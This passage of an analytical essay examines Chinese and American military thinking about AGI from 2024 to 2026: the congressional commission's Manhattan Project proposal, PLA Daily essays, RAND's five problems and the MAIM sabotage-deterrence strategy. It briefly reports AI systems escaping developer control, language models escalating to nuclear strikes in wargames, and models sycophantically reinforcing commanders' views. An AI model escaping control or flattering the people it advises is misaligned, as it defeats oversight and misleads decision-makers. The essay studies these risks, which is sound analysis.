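Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers, and that it may be overestimating AI, but is pressing ahead because it believes that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. The first part of this conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because worry among some writers and hope among others doesn't show that the institution has weighed the dangers and decided to accept them. The articles do show that Chinese officers could read detailed criticism of military AI in their own official newspaper. Takagi later extended the analysis to 2024 and told War on the Rocks that practical uses still dominated, while ideas about directly manipulating enemy leaders remained largely theoretical. RAND (2026), which reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties, links intelligentization to a goal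 of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century, a much slower timetable than a sprint to AGI would require.

### The American memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first such memorandum on AI. An executive order from the previous October had required it. At nearly 40 pages, it was by far the fullest American statement of its kind, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Because it was an order to the departments of state, defence, commerce and others, it committed the government to more than a speech or a strategy would have.

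The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and more safely. According to the National Law Review's summary, Biden put the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, an American counterpart to Sunak's, in charge of guidance on testing AI, and set up a working group on how the government buys it. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases Memorandum on Advancing U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the memorandum's central argument that AI was an "era-defining technology" and that the government had to use it with "responsible speed" or risk "losing ground to strategic competitors". Biden also told agencies to respect civil rights, privacy and safety. O'Shaughnessy had been right that AI would become a national security matter, although the memorandum still addressed some of the concerns that had seemed likely to be dropped.

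In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) took the memorandum as proof that the administration was serious about the danger of losing "the global AI race". The memorandum is competitive, but Biden's wording was milder than Castro's. "Responsible speed" allows for going more slowly when that is the right decision, and it doesn't assume that the competition has an end point.

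### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in its *2024 Report to Congress* that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", one "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Its definition of AGI combined matching people in every cognitive domain with surpassing the best of them at every task.

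They asked Congress to authorise and fund broad, multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in a system that puts urgent defence orders ahead of other orders.

All 12 commissioners, chosen by both parties, approved the report. Their mandate is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress", and they proposed the programme for "congressional consideration". They finished writing on 11 October, before Biden signed the memorandum, so the recommendation was not a response to it.

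A race needs a rival, but the evidence that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission collected mostly showed China behind:

- **Chips:** Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.
- **Computing power:** The United States led, and most Chinese companies could not obtain advanced processors on the same scale.
- **Models:** Industry insiders put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said at least two.
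- **Researchers:** In 2022, 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States and 12% in China.

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. China's share of top researchers was under 3% in 2019, and by June 2024 some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4. The commissioners also described a serious Chinese effort in military AI. They cited a count of AI-related PLA contracts from 2020, in which 38% were for autonomous vehicles and 4% for command and control. Three years later, decision-making was the most popular of Takagi's four areas, so what officers write about may not reflect what the PLA buys. The count is old and covers only public contracts, as the commissioners acknowledged.

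The commissioners did not mention AGI, or a Chinese programme to build it, anywhere in the chapter's long section on AI. Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission receives classified briefings, so there may be secret evidence. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave Axios (2025) a different justification. He had told his colleagues that "we should assume" China might surprise them at any time, and that they shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to discover it was ahead.

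Kuiken's argument has some force. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Americans who had thought China was further behind. If AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. But the same reasoning can justify a race against any capable country, whatever it is doing. DeepSeek's success was evidence that Chinese engineers were good, but it did not settle whether the Chinese state had decided to pursue AGI.

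Some of the press reported the advice as government policy. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributed it to Congress, although the article's first sentence correctly named a commission. Valverde (2024) wrote in *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* that Congress was considering the programme. The Washington Times was more careful and referred to a "congressionally chartered panel". In China, the state-owned China Daily (2024) quoted an expert who used the proposal to argue that Washington saw almost all Chinese technology as a threat, which left it "nowhere to go in terms of cooperation".

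### How well the Manhattan Project analogy fits

The comparison with the Manhattan Project outlasted the recommendation, and later American programmes borrowed it. The project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Part of the comparison is sound. Kuiken told Axios that both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings relied on contracts with industry, and companies such as DuPont did build and run bomb plants. If that is all the commissioners meant, they were proposing a large procurement programme with priority access to supplies. But no company would have built an atomic bomb in 1942 without government money, whereas by 2024 AI companies were already spending billions of dollars of their own. The commissioners therefore needed to explain what public money would add.

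The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits badly on secrecy. The government hid that project from most members of Congress, while the commissioners announced their proposal publicly, and China Daily reported on it nine days later. AI companies sell access to their models, recruit abroad and sometimes publish the models for anyone to download. The commissioners complained that Chinese firms were building on American open models. A programme as secret as the original would have to end much of this, at great commercial cost, and the commissioners did not propose that. Secrecy did not work for long the first time either, as Soviet spies got into the project and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

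The bomb was also a much clearer goal than AGI. The physicists knew what they were building, and one explosion in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 proved that they had built it. The commission's definition of AGI has two thresholds, so a contractor could claim success at the lower one while Congress was still waiting for the higher.

American scientists had good reason to fear a German bomb, but Germany had scaled back its effort in 1942, and the Americans didn't learn this until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then resigned. Almost everyone else kept working, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan. The commission used the Manhattan Project as a model, but the project is also a warning about the commission's reasoning, because fear of a rival started a programme that continued after the reason for it had gone. By racing openly, the United States might also create the competitor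 that the commission assumes it already has. China has its own precedent in Project 596, the national programme that produced its first atomic bomb in 1964, and the commissioners described that programme in the same chapter.

The analogy is weakest on control, because an atomic bomb has no aims and cannot improve itself. When Axios asked Kuiken about the risk of people losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, but added that the country would have to confront "risks along the way". His preference would be reasonable if the winner could control what it had built, but the commissioners' recommendation included no plan to ensure this.

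## Chinese military writing on AGI, 2025 to 2026

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is probably the fullest public discussion of AGI by Chinese military writers. Rong and Hu, both professors at China's National Defense University, published it two months after the American commission proposed racing to AGI. They asked whether anyone would be able to control AGI and expected it to make surprise attacks more tempting, but they did not call on China to build it first.

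### Who wrote the essay and where it ran

The essay filled page 7 of *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. It was part of a column on intelligentized warfare that had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023, so AI was a routine topic there even if AGI was not. The newspaper's readers are mostly serving troops and paramilitary police. Only the day before, DeepSeek had released the model that startled Americans, so the essay was almost certainly not a response to it.

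Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng worked at the university's College of Joint Operations. The university trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, through which the party runs the armed forces. Hu, who became a major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order for one of Hu's decorations. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform. Commanders are therefore likely to know what Hu thinks, but the essay is a newspaper commentary and does not commit the PLA to anything.

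Readers who don't know Chinese rely mostly on a translation posted on the online forum LessWrong more than a year later. The translator produced it with the help of AI, then edited and annotated it, so it is a more reliable guide to the argument than to the exact wording.

The Chinese term is less ambiguous here than in the five-year plan, because Rong and Hu write 通用人工智能 once and then switch to the English letters "AGI", which an editor's note defines as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But they don't keep to that definition. They later call large language models "a representative form of AGI" and write in the present tense that AGI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Some of their claims are therefore about the chatbots of 2025, and others are about systems that didn't yet exist.

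### The four questions

Rong and Hu reject what they describe as a common view, that large AI models will only make existing weapons work better and that hopes of a military revolution will fade as earlier hopes for cyberweapons did. They argue that AGI would react faster and know more than any human and, more importantly, would speed up science and technology. This is close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, though they don't say that AGI would design its own successors. They then ask four questions about how AGI would affect war.

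Rong and Hu argue that AGI may well make war more likely. Some scholars hope it would end war, because the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when one side misjudges the other's strength or will. If AGI gave both sides accurate estimates, the weaker side would know it was going to lose and would settle. Rong and Hu accept that AGI could prevent a good deal of miscalculation, but they say some wars have other causes. In their view, AGI would also add a new "artificial intelligence fog", because its workings are opaque and nobody has experience of using it in war. They add that accurate predictions might make leaders overconfident and encourage desperate gambles. Their most serious concern is that AGI would favour the attacker, so the best defence would be to strike first.

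They add that AGI would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that countries falling behind would probably send immature versions into battle. The first claim is truer of using AI than of building it, because anyone can download an open model, but training the most capable models takes computing power that few countries have.

AGI might instead keep the peace as the ultimate deterrent, a weapon so powerful that nobody can use it, but Rong and Hu see two obstacles. The first is that nobody has fought with AGI, so each side would find the other's strength hard to assess and could easily overestimate it. Nuclear deterrence has been steadier partly because everyone knows what the bombs do. The second is deciding who gives the order to fire. Leaving that authority with people makes the threat much weaker, because they may hesitate, but handing it to AGI means that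 machines decide whether people live or die.

Rong and Hu cite, as a warning, wargames in which large language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even when playing a neutral country. They credit the research to Cornell University, which only hosted the paper online. Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and Northeastern University ran the experiment with a wargaming group at the Hoover Institution. All five models they tested escalated. The models dated from 2023 and were playing a text game, so the result is a reason for caution but not a forecast. Rong and Hu also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They don't say whether they think people could control AGI.

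Rong and Hu are firmer about the nature of war. They conclude that AGI may change war's form but not its essence, because one side will still be forcing its will on the other. They consider that machines might replace soldiers, and that a simulation might settle a war before anyone fired. They also take seriously the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that computers with a command of language won't need killer robots because they can persuade people to pull the trigger. AGI, they write, could fake events on the battlefield, shape public opinion before a conflict and weaken an enemy's will to fight, which are the aims of cognitive domain operations. They argue that ethical and political decisions must stay with people, because the moral judgement behind those decisions comes from culture, history and values that AI can't fully copy.

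Rong and Hu's last question is whether AGI would overturn the theory of war. They think it might help revise the theory, since people have already fed classic works into language models and received views that were "not without originality". But they hold that war is also a practical skill, and that AGI can never master that side of it. They offer no evidence that it never could, and machines that ran weapons and logistics in real campaigns would gain a kind of practical experience.

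They end with two priorities for the coming years: learning to work with AGI and guarding against an enemy's AGI "surprise strike". The Chinese word, 突袭, means a sudden military attack, not a technological breakthrough. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang warns that people who think they have covered 90% of the road to general AI often find they have barely covered 10%.

Rong and Hu see a rival's AGI as a reason for study, oversight and better defences, whereas the American commissioners had seen it as a reason to build AGI first. Rong and Hu don't say when AGI will arrive or discuss which country is ahead. In securitization theory's terms, they describe a grave threat but don't ask for exceptional measures.

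### The first-strike argument in invented numbers

Gubrud warned in 1997 that advanced AI would reward whoever struck first. Rong and Hu reach the same conclusion in one sentence, without explaining their reasoning. The hypothetical example below fills in the missing steps, using numbers and countries that are not from their essay.

Suppose that Norland faces a hostile neighbour, Sudland. If Norland strikes first, it pays a cost of 20 in casualties, lost allies and whatever damage a weakened Sudland can still do. If Sudland strikes first, Norland pays 100. If nobody strikes, it pays nothing. Let *p* be the chance, in Norland's estimate, that Sudland will attack. Waiting then costs Norland 100 × *p* on average, while striking costs 20 for certain. Norland does better by striking if 100 × *p* is more than 20, which means if *p* is above 20%. In general:

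threshold = cost of striking first ÷ cost of suffering a first strike

| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of suffering a first strike | Norland strikes if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| AGI doubles the damage from Sudland's strike | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| AGI halves the cost of Norland's own strike | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Sudland can retaliate with nuclear weapons | 90 | 100 | 90% |

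If Norland puts the chance of an attack at 15%, its expected loss from waiting is initially 15, less than the 20 it would lose by striking, so it waits. If AGI doubles the damage Sudland can do without making Sudland more hostile, the expected loss from waiting rises to 30 and Norland strikes.

Official language can have the same effect by raising *p*. Suppose that, with the original costs, Norland's analysts start with a 12% estimate that Sudland is planning an attack, safely below the threshold. Then a Sudland general writes in the army newspaper that whoever uses AGI first will win before the enemy can react. The analysts think a government planning an attack would publish such an article 60% of the time, and a peaceful one 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 Sudlands, 120 would be planning an attack and 72 of those would publish the article, as would 264 of the 880 peaceful ones. So 72 of the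 336 that publish are planning an attack, and the article raises the analysts' estimate to about 21%, which is above the threshold.

The result depends on how unusual the article is. If generals in peaceful and warlike countries are equally likely to write like this, the article is not evidence of hostile intent and the estimate should stay at 12%. An analyst who mistakes a routine commentary for a sign of government intent could therefore help start a war that nobody had planned. Sudland's officers can make the same calculations. If they learn that Norland is close to striking, their own estimate rises, which gives them more reason to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960, when people worried about nuclear bombers and missiles.

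The most important omission from the simple version, shown in the last row of the table, is nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, many on submarines or mobile launchers that are hard to find. As long as enough would survive an attack, striking first is nearly as bad as being second, so there is little incentive to do it. That incentive therefore depends largely on whether AGI could find and destroy those weapons, which Rong and Hu don't discuss.

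The model also gives Norland only two choices, while a real government could disperse its forces, call its rival, or wait a day for better intelligence. It leaves out the motive Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about, a state's fear that its rival will soon be too far ahead. That fear makes race framing dangerous even if *p* is zero.

### What else Chinese officers were writing

Three weeks before the AGI essay, *PLA Daily* took a much firmer position on who should make decisions in battle. Its New Year's Eve 2024 article recommended that "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders would make the final decisions. The article argued that AI has no self-awareness, can't take responsibility for its choices and stays within the limits of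 its algorithms, so its responses often lack originality. That position is close to official policy. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden in Peru that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

Most Chinese military writing on AI is more practical than either article. A RAND review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found that this writing focused on "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Engineers were working on AI that could spot small targets, recognise radar signals, track ships, guide missiles and coordinate swarms of drones. *PLA Daily* printed one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains.

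One of these ran in the same column as the AGI essay, two days later. As Wang and colleagues recount, Gao and Chen, from an air-defence brigade in the command that faces Taiwan, proposed assigning strikes the way an app dispatches orders. Headquarters would publish a list of targets in real time. Software would compare the available weapons, assign each strike and close the kill chain "autonomously". A commander could still approve the list, but would have few decisions left once the software started matching weapons to targets. Evidently, officers could endorse human command in general and still propose systems that left people little time to exercise it.

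Logistics was the other main subject. Army, navy and air force units reported using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers proposed using AI to predict aircraft fuel needs and humanoid robots to print spare parts on the battlefield. Wang and colleagues found reports of real use in logistics and training, but only concepts for faster combat decisions and weapons that cooperate. In January 2026, though, Chinese state television reported tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones.

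The RAND team also noticed how little the PLA's authors wrote about AI escaping control, crises escalating or weapons of mass destruction spreading. The authors may not have been interested, may have discussed these things in classified journals, or may have thought that civilian specialists should deal with them. Rong and Hu, however, wrote about both escalation and loss of control in a newspaper that the team searched, during the period that it covered (January 2024 to July 2025), yet the review doesn't cite them. Takagi had found both worries in *PLA Daily* in 2023. The choice of sources probably helps explain why the team found so little, since many of the journals publish engineering papers on subjects such as radar signals, whose authors have no particular reason to discuss how wars start.

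By 2026 the PLA could study the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which a commentator in *PLA Daily* called a "turning point" because AI had for the first time played a part in the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets and assessing the results. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that the commentator thought a rapid shift to AI was "inevitable" and urged the PLA to speed it up. The commentator's argument is based on AI that armies already have, so it supports faster adoption but not a race to AGI. A campaign against a much weaker opponent is also limited evidence about a war between equals, who could jam and deceive each other's systems.

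One application the commentator praised was early warning that predicts what an enemy intends to do. Such a system would produce the *p* in the invented example, and Blainey's argument suggests that accurate predictions would prevent some wars. Another *PLA Daily* article from 2026 gives a reason to doubt that the predictions would be accurate. It called AI models' tendency to agree with their users, even when the users are plainly wrong, a "severe threat", according to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. In a headquarters, a model could reinforce what a commander already believed and leave out the alternatives. For example, it could estimate a high probability of attack because the commander expected one.

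This fear is more ordinary than Hinton's, and it applies to models that armies are installing now. The essay on AGI had no visible follow-up. According to the notes accompanying the translation of Rong and Hu, PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying AI and using DeepSeek's models.

### The dispute over what Beijing wants

Western specialists disagree about whether the Chinese state is trying to build AGI. Much of the dispute concerns *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The plan calls for AI to be in wide use by 2027 in six fields, which China Daily lists as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. It also sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, which should pass 70% by 2027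 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have an economy and society that run on AI. A commentary in the South China Morning Post observed that the plan stops short of pursuing AGI.

These are targets for diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy and government. Building AGI is neither necessary nor sufficient for China to meet any of them.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had co-written the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, took a sceptical view in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a June 2025 paper. According to a summary published with the translation of Rong and Hu, Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort and argued that the story of a race served Western companies. A contributor to The Wire China made a similar case in September 2025 in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. The companies' interest is a good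 reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't show that those claims are false.

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) reports few mentions of AGI in national policy. China's 2017 AI plan mentions general AI once, in passing. The August 2025 plan doesn't refer to it directly, and Xi did not mention it at the Politburo's April 2025 study session. Where the term does appear, as in some city policies, Chan thinks it usually means general-purpose AI, because those policies offer the same support for data, computing and applications as any other AI policy.

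One of Chan's texts gives only weak support to the general-purpose reading. After the Politburo's sentence of April 2023, the party newspaper *People's Daily* contrasted general AI with "specialized" AI, which favours that reading. But it also called general AI "strong AI", a common name for a machine with a human-like mind, and said it draws inferences the way people do.

Chan's argument from behaviour is better. If Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, it would be doing at least some of the following:

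- It would import as many of Nvidia's H200 AI chips as it could get. Instead it has limited imports to leave room for Chinese chipmakers.
- It would take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and pool their computing power. There is no sign of this.
- It would keep the best Chinese models secret. Instead it promotes open models, which Americans can use too.

Matthew Johnson made the opposite case for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025. Johnson thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Beijing wants diffusion or AGI, because the party sees them as two halves of one strategy, in which wide use of AI brings growth and legitimacy and frontier research brings control of the technology. As evidence, Johnson traces the phrase "general AI" through eight years of policy. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition that drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui drew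 more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided general AI into several branches, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

Much of this evidence depends on translating the phrase as "artificial general intelligence". Johnson doesn't address the alternative, "general-purpose AI", which seems to fit a contest for companies with useful applications better. Johnson also counts documents that don't contain the phrase, claiming that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" and that the targets for AI agents in the August 2025 plan amount to "applied AGI". By that standard, it is hard to see how any ambitious Chinese AI policy could count against the theory.

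Johnson's best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two national ministries have backed since 2020. Its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, which cannot mean factory software under any translation. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's leading state-funded institutes were exploring routes to AGI besides large language models. A later study, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes a nationwide move towards one of these routes, in which AI learns through robots, drones and vehicles.

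These findings expose a limit in Chan's three signs, which would reveal a crash programme that trained enormous models on every available chip but might miss a slower effort through robotics or brain science. Such an effort would need less computing power and could look like industrial policy, but it isn't what the American commissioners had in mind when they proposed a race. Chan has good evidence that China isn't running a crash programme, and Johnson is also right that parts of the Chinese state fund research into human-level AI.

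Chinese companies are much more open about their aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Moonshot's founder said the company's name refers to its mission of reaching AGI. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point toward a superintelligence that could keep improving itself. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that NBC News took Wu's speech as a challenge to the belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

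Beijing has not discouraged this talk, and China's premier met the founder of another AGI company, MiniMax, in early 2026. But a company's ambition doesn't mean the government has ordered it, in China or in the United States. Chinese companies also have fewer resources than their language suggests. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's model team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Chan also finds that Chinese technologists seldom expect the winner to take everything. Yao Shunyu, a scientist who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has proved it, and sometimes do better, a view that gives those who hold it less reason to panic about coming second.

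*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, judges that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. The report also questions what a country would gain by winning a race to AGI, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail.

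This evidence is weakest on defence, where Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged being unable to see what China was doing. The documents and companies Chan examined are mostly civilian. The RAND review covers only what the PLA lets outsiders read, and for many journals its team had to work from abstracts or summaries. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of the advanced chips that Chinese companies already struggle to obtain. But a few hundred military researchers working on a different route to AGI would need far fewer chips, and might leave no public trace for years.

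## Washington between winning a race and planning for AGI, January 2025 to August 2026

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, described AI mainly as an industry for the United States to dominate. Meanwhile, RAND analysts, members of Congress and a few military writers treated AGI as something that may never happen but that armed forces should plan for anyway. Both groups talked about competing with China, and because they can use the same words, a reader in Beijing has to work out whether a speaker wants American companies to outsell Chinese ones or fears a Chinese superweapon.

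### Dominance without AGI

In his first week back in office, President Trump signed an order that made American "global AI dominance" official policy. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, is the fullest account of that policy and lists nearly a hundred steps for federal agencies. It argues, without appealing to AGI or superintelligence, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It calls for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications.

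The planners also called for research into controlling AI systems, and for tests of whether advanced models could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. But they treated these as risks to manage while the industry grew. Some hawks found the approach too commercial. NIPP, a defence think tank, complained that the plan mentions China only twice and "lacks geopolitical perspective". It found a similar economic emphasis in the National Security Strategy of November 2025.

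In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That is close to the more ambitious translation of China's 2017 goal, and it describes a contest for influence, which doesn't require anyone to build AGI.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an AI programme for scientific research, with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, the Energy Department will connect its supercomputers and scientific data to robotic laboratories. In such a "closed-loop" system, AI proposes experiments, robots run them and the results shape the next proposals. The administration hoped to make federal research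 in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors much more productive within a decade. In the fact sheet, the White House promises "to win and stay ahead in the AI race" but does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The Manhattan Project comparison fits the Genesis Mission better than it fitted the AGI programme that a congressional commission proposed in 2024. The government already owned the laboratories, some of which date from the original project, and no company had its own version of the whole network. Better chips and faster research could also speed up AI development, which is one part of an intelligence explosion, but the White House presented the mission as a tool for scientists.

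### RAND's five problems

A Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity heard more directly about AGI on 25 March 2025, when RAND's director for global and emerging risks testified. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Mitre then described five problems that AGI might cause.

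1. One country might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which AI finds and exploits so many flaws in an enemy's computer defences that the attacker gains a decisive advantage. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate.
2. The balance of power might shift more gradually as armed forces adopt AGI. It could favour those who find targets over those who hide, for example, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. It could also change whether it is better to command from the centre or let units decide for themselves.
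3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" for people who want to build dangerous weapons but lack the training. It would explain each step and put it in context, as a good teacher does.
4. AGI might become an actor in its own right. A system that can program well might escape from the computers where its developers keep it and pursue its own ends across the internet.
5. The pursuit of AGI might cause a conflict before anyone succeeds, because each side's attempt to get ahead could alarm the other.

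Being first is a large advantage only with the wonder weapon. If the shift is gradual, the advantage goes to the country that makes the best use of AGI, which depends on diffusion. Malicious mentors and escaped systems would be dangerous even if American companies built them. A government that races to get the wonder weapon first makes conflict more likely and leaves its engineers less time to prevent an escape.

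Mitre's advice was accordingly modest. It recommended that officials learn what the technology can do, since companies rather than the government are building it, and let military users experiment with it. It also recommended preparing plans for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. Mitre put no probabilities on any of the five problems, but even a fairly small probability can justify the cost of a contingency plan, whereas a crash programme needs a much stronger justification.

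RAND also began to rehearse such emergencies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants respond to a crisis under the guidance of a mock national security adviser. Each scenario combines an immediate threat to American security or the economy with a sign that AI is about to transform the world.

These exercises are a good way to find out where responsibilities are unclear. They are not evidence that AGI will arrive as a crisis, because the designers build the crisis into the scenario. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape and to follow the path of earlier "non-kinetic" technologies, which don't work by physical destruction. If that is right, there may never be an identifiable day after AGI's arrival.

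### The committee that Congress created

Section 1535 set up the Pentagon's AI futures committee in December 2025 for senior officers and officials to consider questions like these. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on the provision the day after lawmakers unveiled the compromise text of the defence bill. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officer of each service and the officials responsible for research, intelligence, finance and weapons buying.

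Congress made the committee's task broader and more cautious than Senator Rounds had proposed in his U.S. Senate bill.

| Subject | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| AI for the Pentagon to adopt | AGI | "Advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Rivals | Their progress "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Also technical guardrails, human decision-making and a way for people to override AI |
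| Resources | New funding methods, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | A broad estimate of the money, people and infrastructure needed |

The small change in the second row is important because Rounds's wording presupposes that America's rivals are trying to build AGI, while the act's wording allows the committee to find that they aren't. Western specialists disagree about whether Beijing wants AGI at all, so Congress was right to leave that question to the committee.

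The committee will also have to define AGI, because Congress did not. Lawfare describes the common understanding as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking, but the members could choose an easier or harder test. Their choice will affect how close AGI appears in their report to Congress, due in January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, but Congress did not require any earlier publication, so outsiders have little basis yet for judging the committee's work.

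### Deterrence by sabotage

A few weeks before Mitre testified, three well-known figures had proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from winning. Dan Hendrycks is a leading advocate of AI safety. Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged the United States in 2021 to win the AI competition. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company with a Pentagon contract. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, rests on an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As summarized in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), the reasoning goes roughly like this:

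1. A state that hurries to build superintelligence endangers every other state. If it loses control, everyone is at risk. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals.
2. Rivals that want to survive therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means. They can spy on the project and disrupt it with covert cyberattacks. If that fails, they can attack its data centres, which are large, fixed and hard to protect.
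4. Each state knows that its rivals can do this, so it expects any bid for sole control to fail.
5. States therefore hold back from such bids, though they continue to compete in ordinary uses of AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and explain in advance how they would escalate. They also want to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. They think a Manhattan Project for AGI would be a mistake because it would invite sabotage.

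Some invented numbers show what step 4 requires. Suppose that Norland would gain 100 from superintelligence but lose 50 if Sudland sabotaged the attempt. Norland will hold back only if it puts the chance of successful sabotage above two-thirds, where its expected loss equals its expected gain. To succeed, Sudland must notice the project in time, be willing to act, and do enough damage. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and Norland holds back. If each has an 80% chance, the total is about 51%, so Norland goes ahead even though sabotage is more likely than not to work.

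A supporter of MAIM could reply that the prize of 100 is too high, since Norland might lose control of what it builds. If the prize is worth only 50, the threshold falls to 50%, and the weaker chain of 80% chances is just enough. The strategy works better the more governments fear losing control of superintelligence.

Noticing the project in time may be the hardest part. In a nuclear crisis, a government threatens to answer an attack that everybody would see, but under MAIM it has to act before the dangerous event, against work that may look from outside like any other activity in a data centre. Spies have no test for when a project has become intolerable. Nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines, and uncertainty about where the line is can make people careful, but it can also lead a state to cross a line without knowing it.

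Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Washington think tank IAPS, argues that the speed of AI progress also matters. China won't see what is happening in time if AI improves too quickly, and the United States may never get a decisive advantage if it improves too slowly. Progress over months or years would probably give China time to respond, unless an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms caused a jump.

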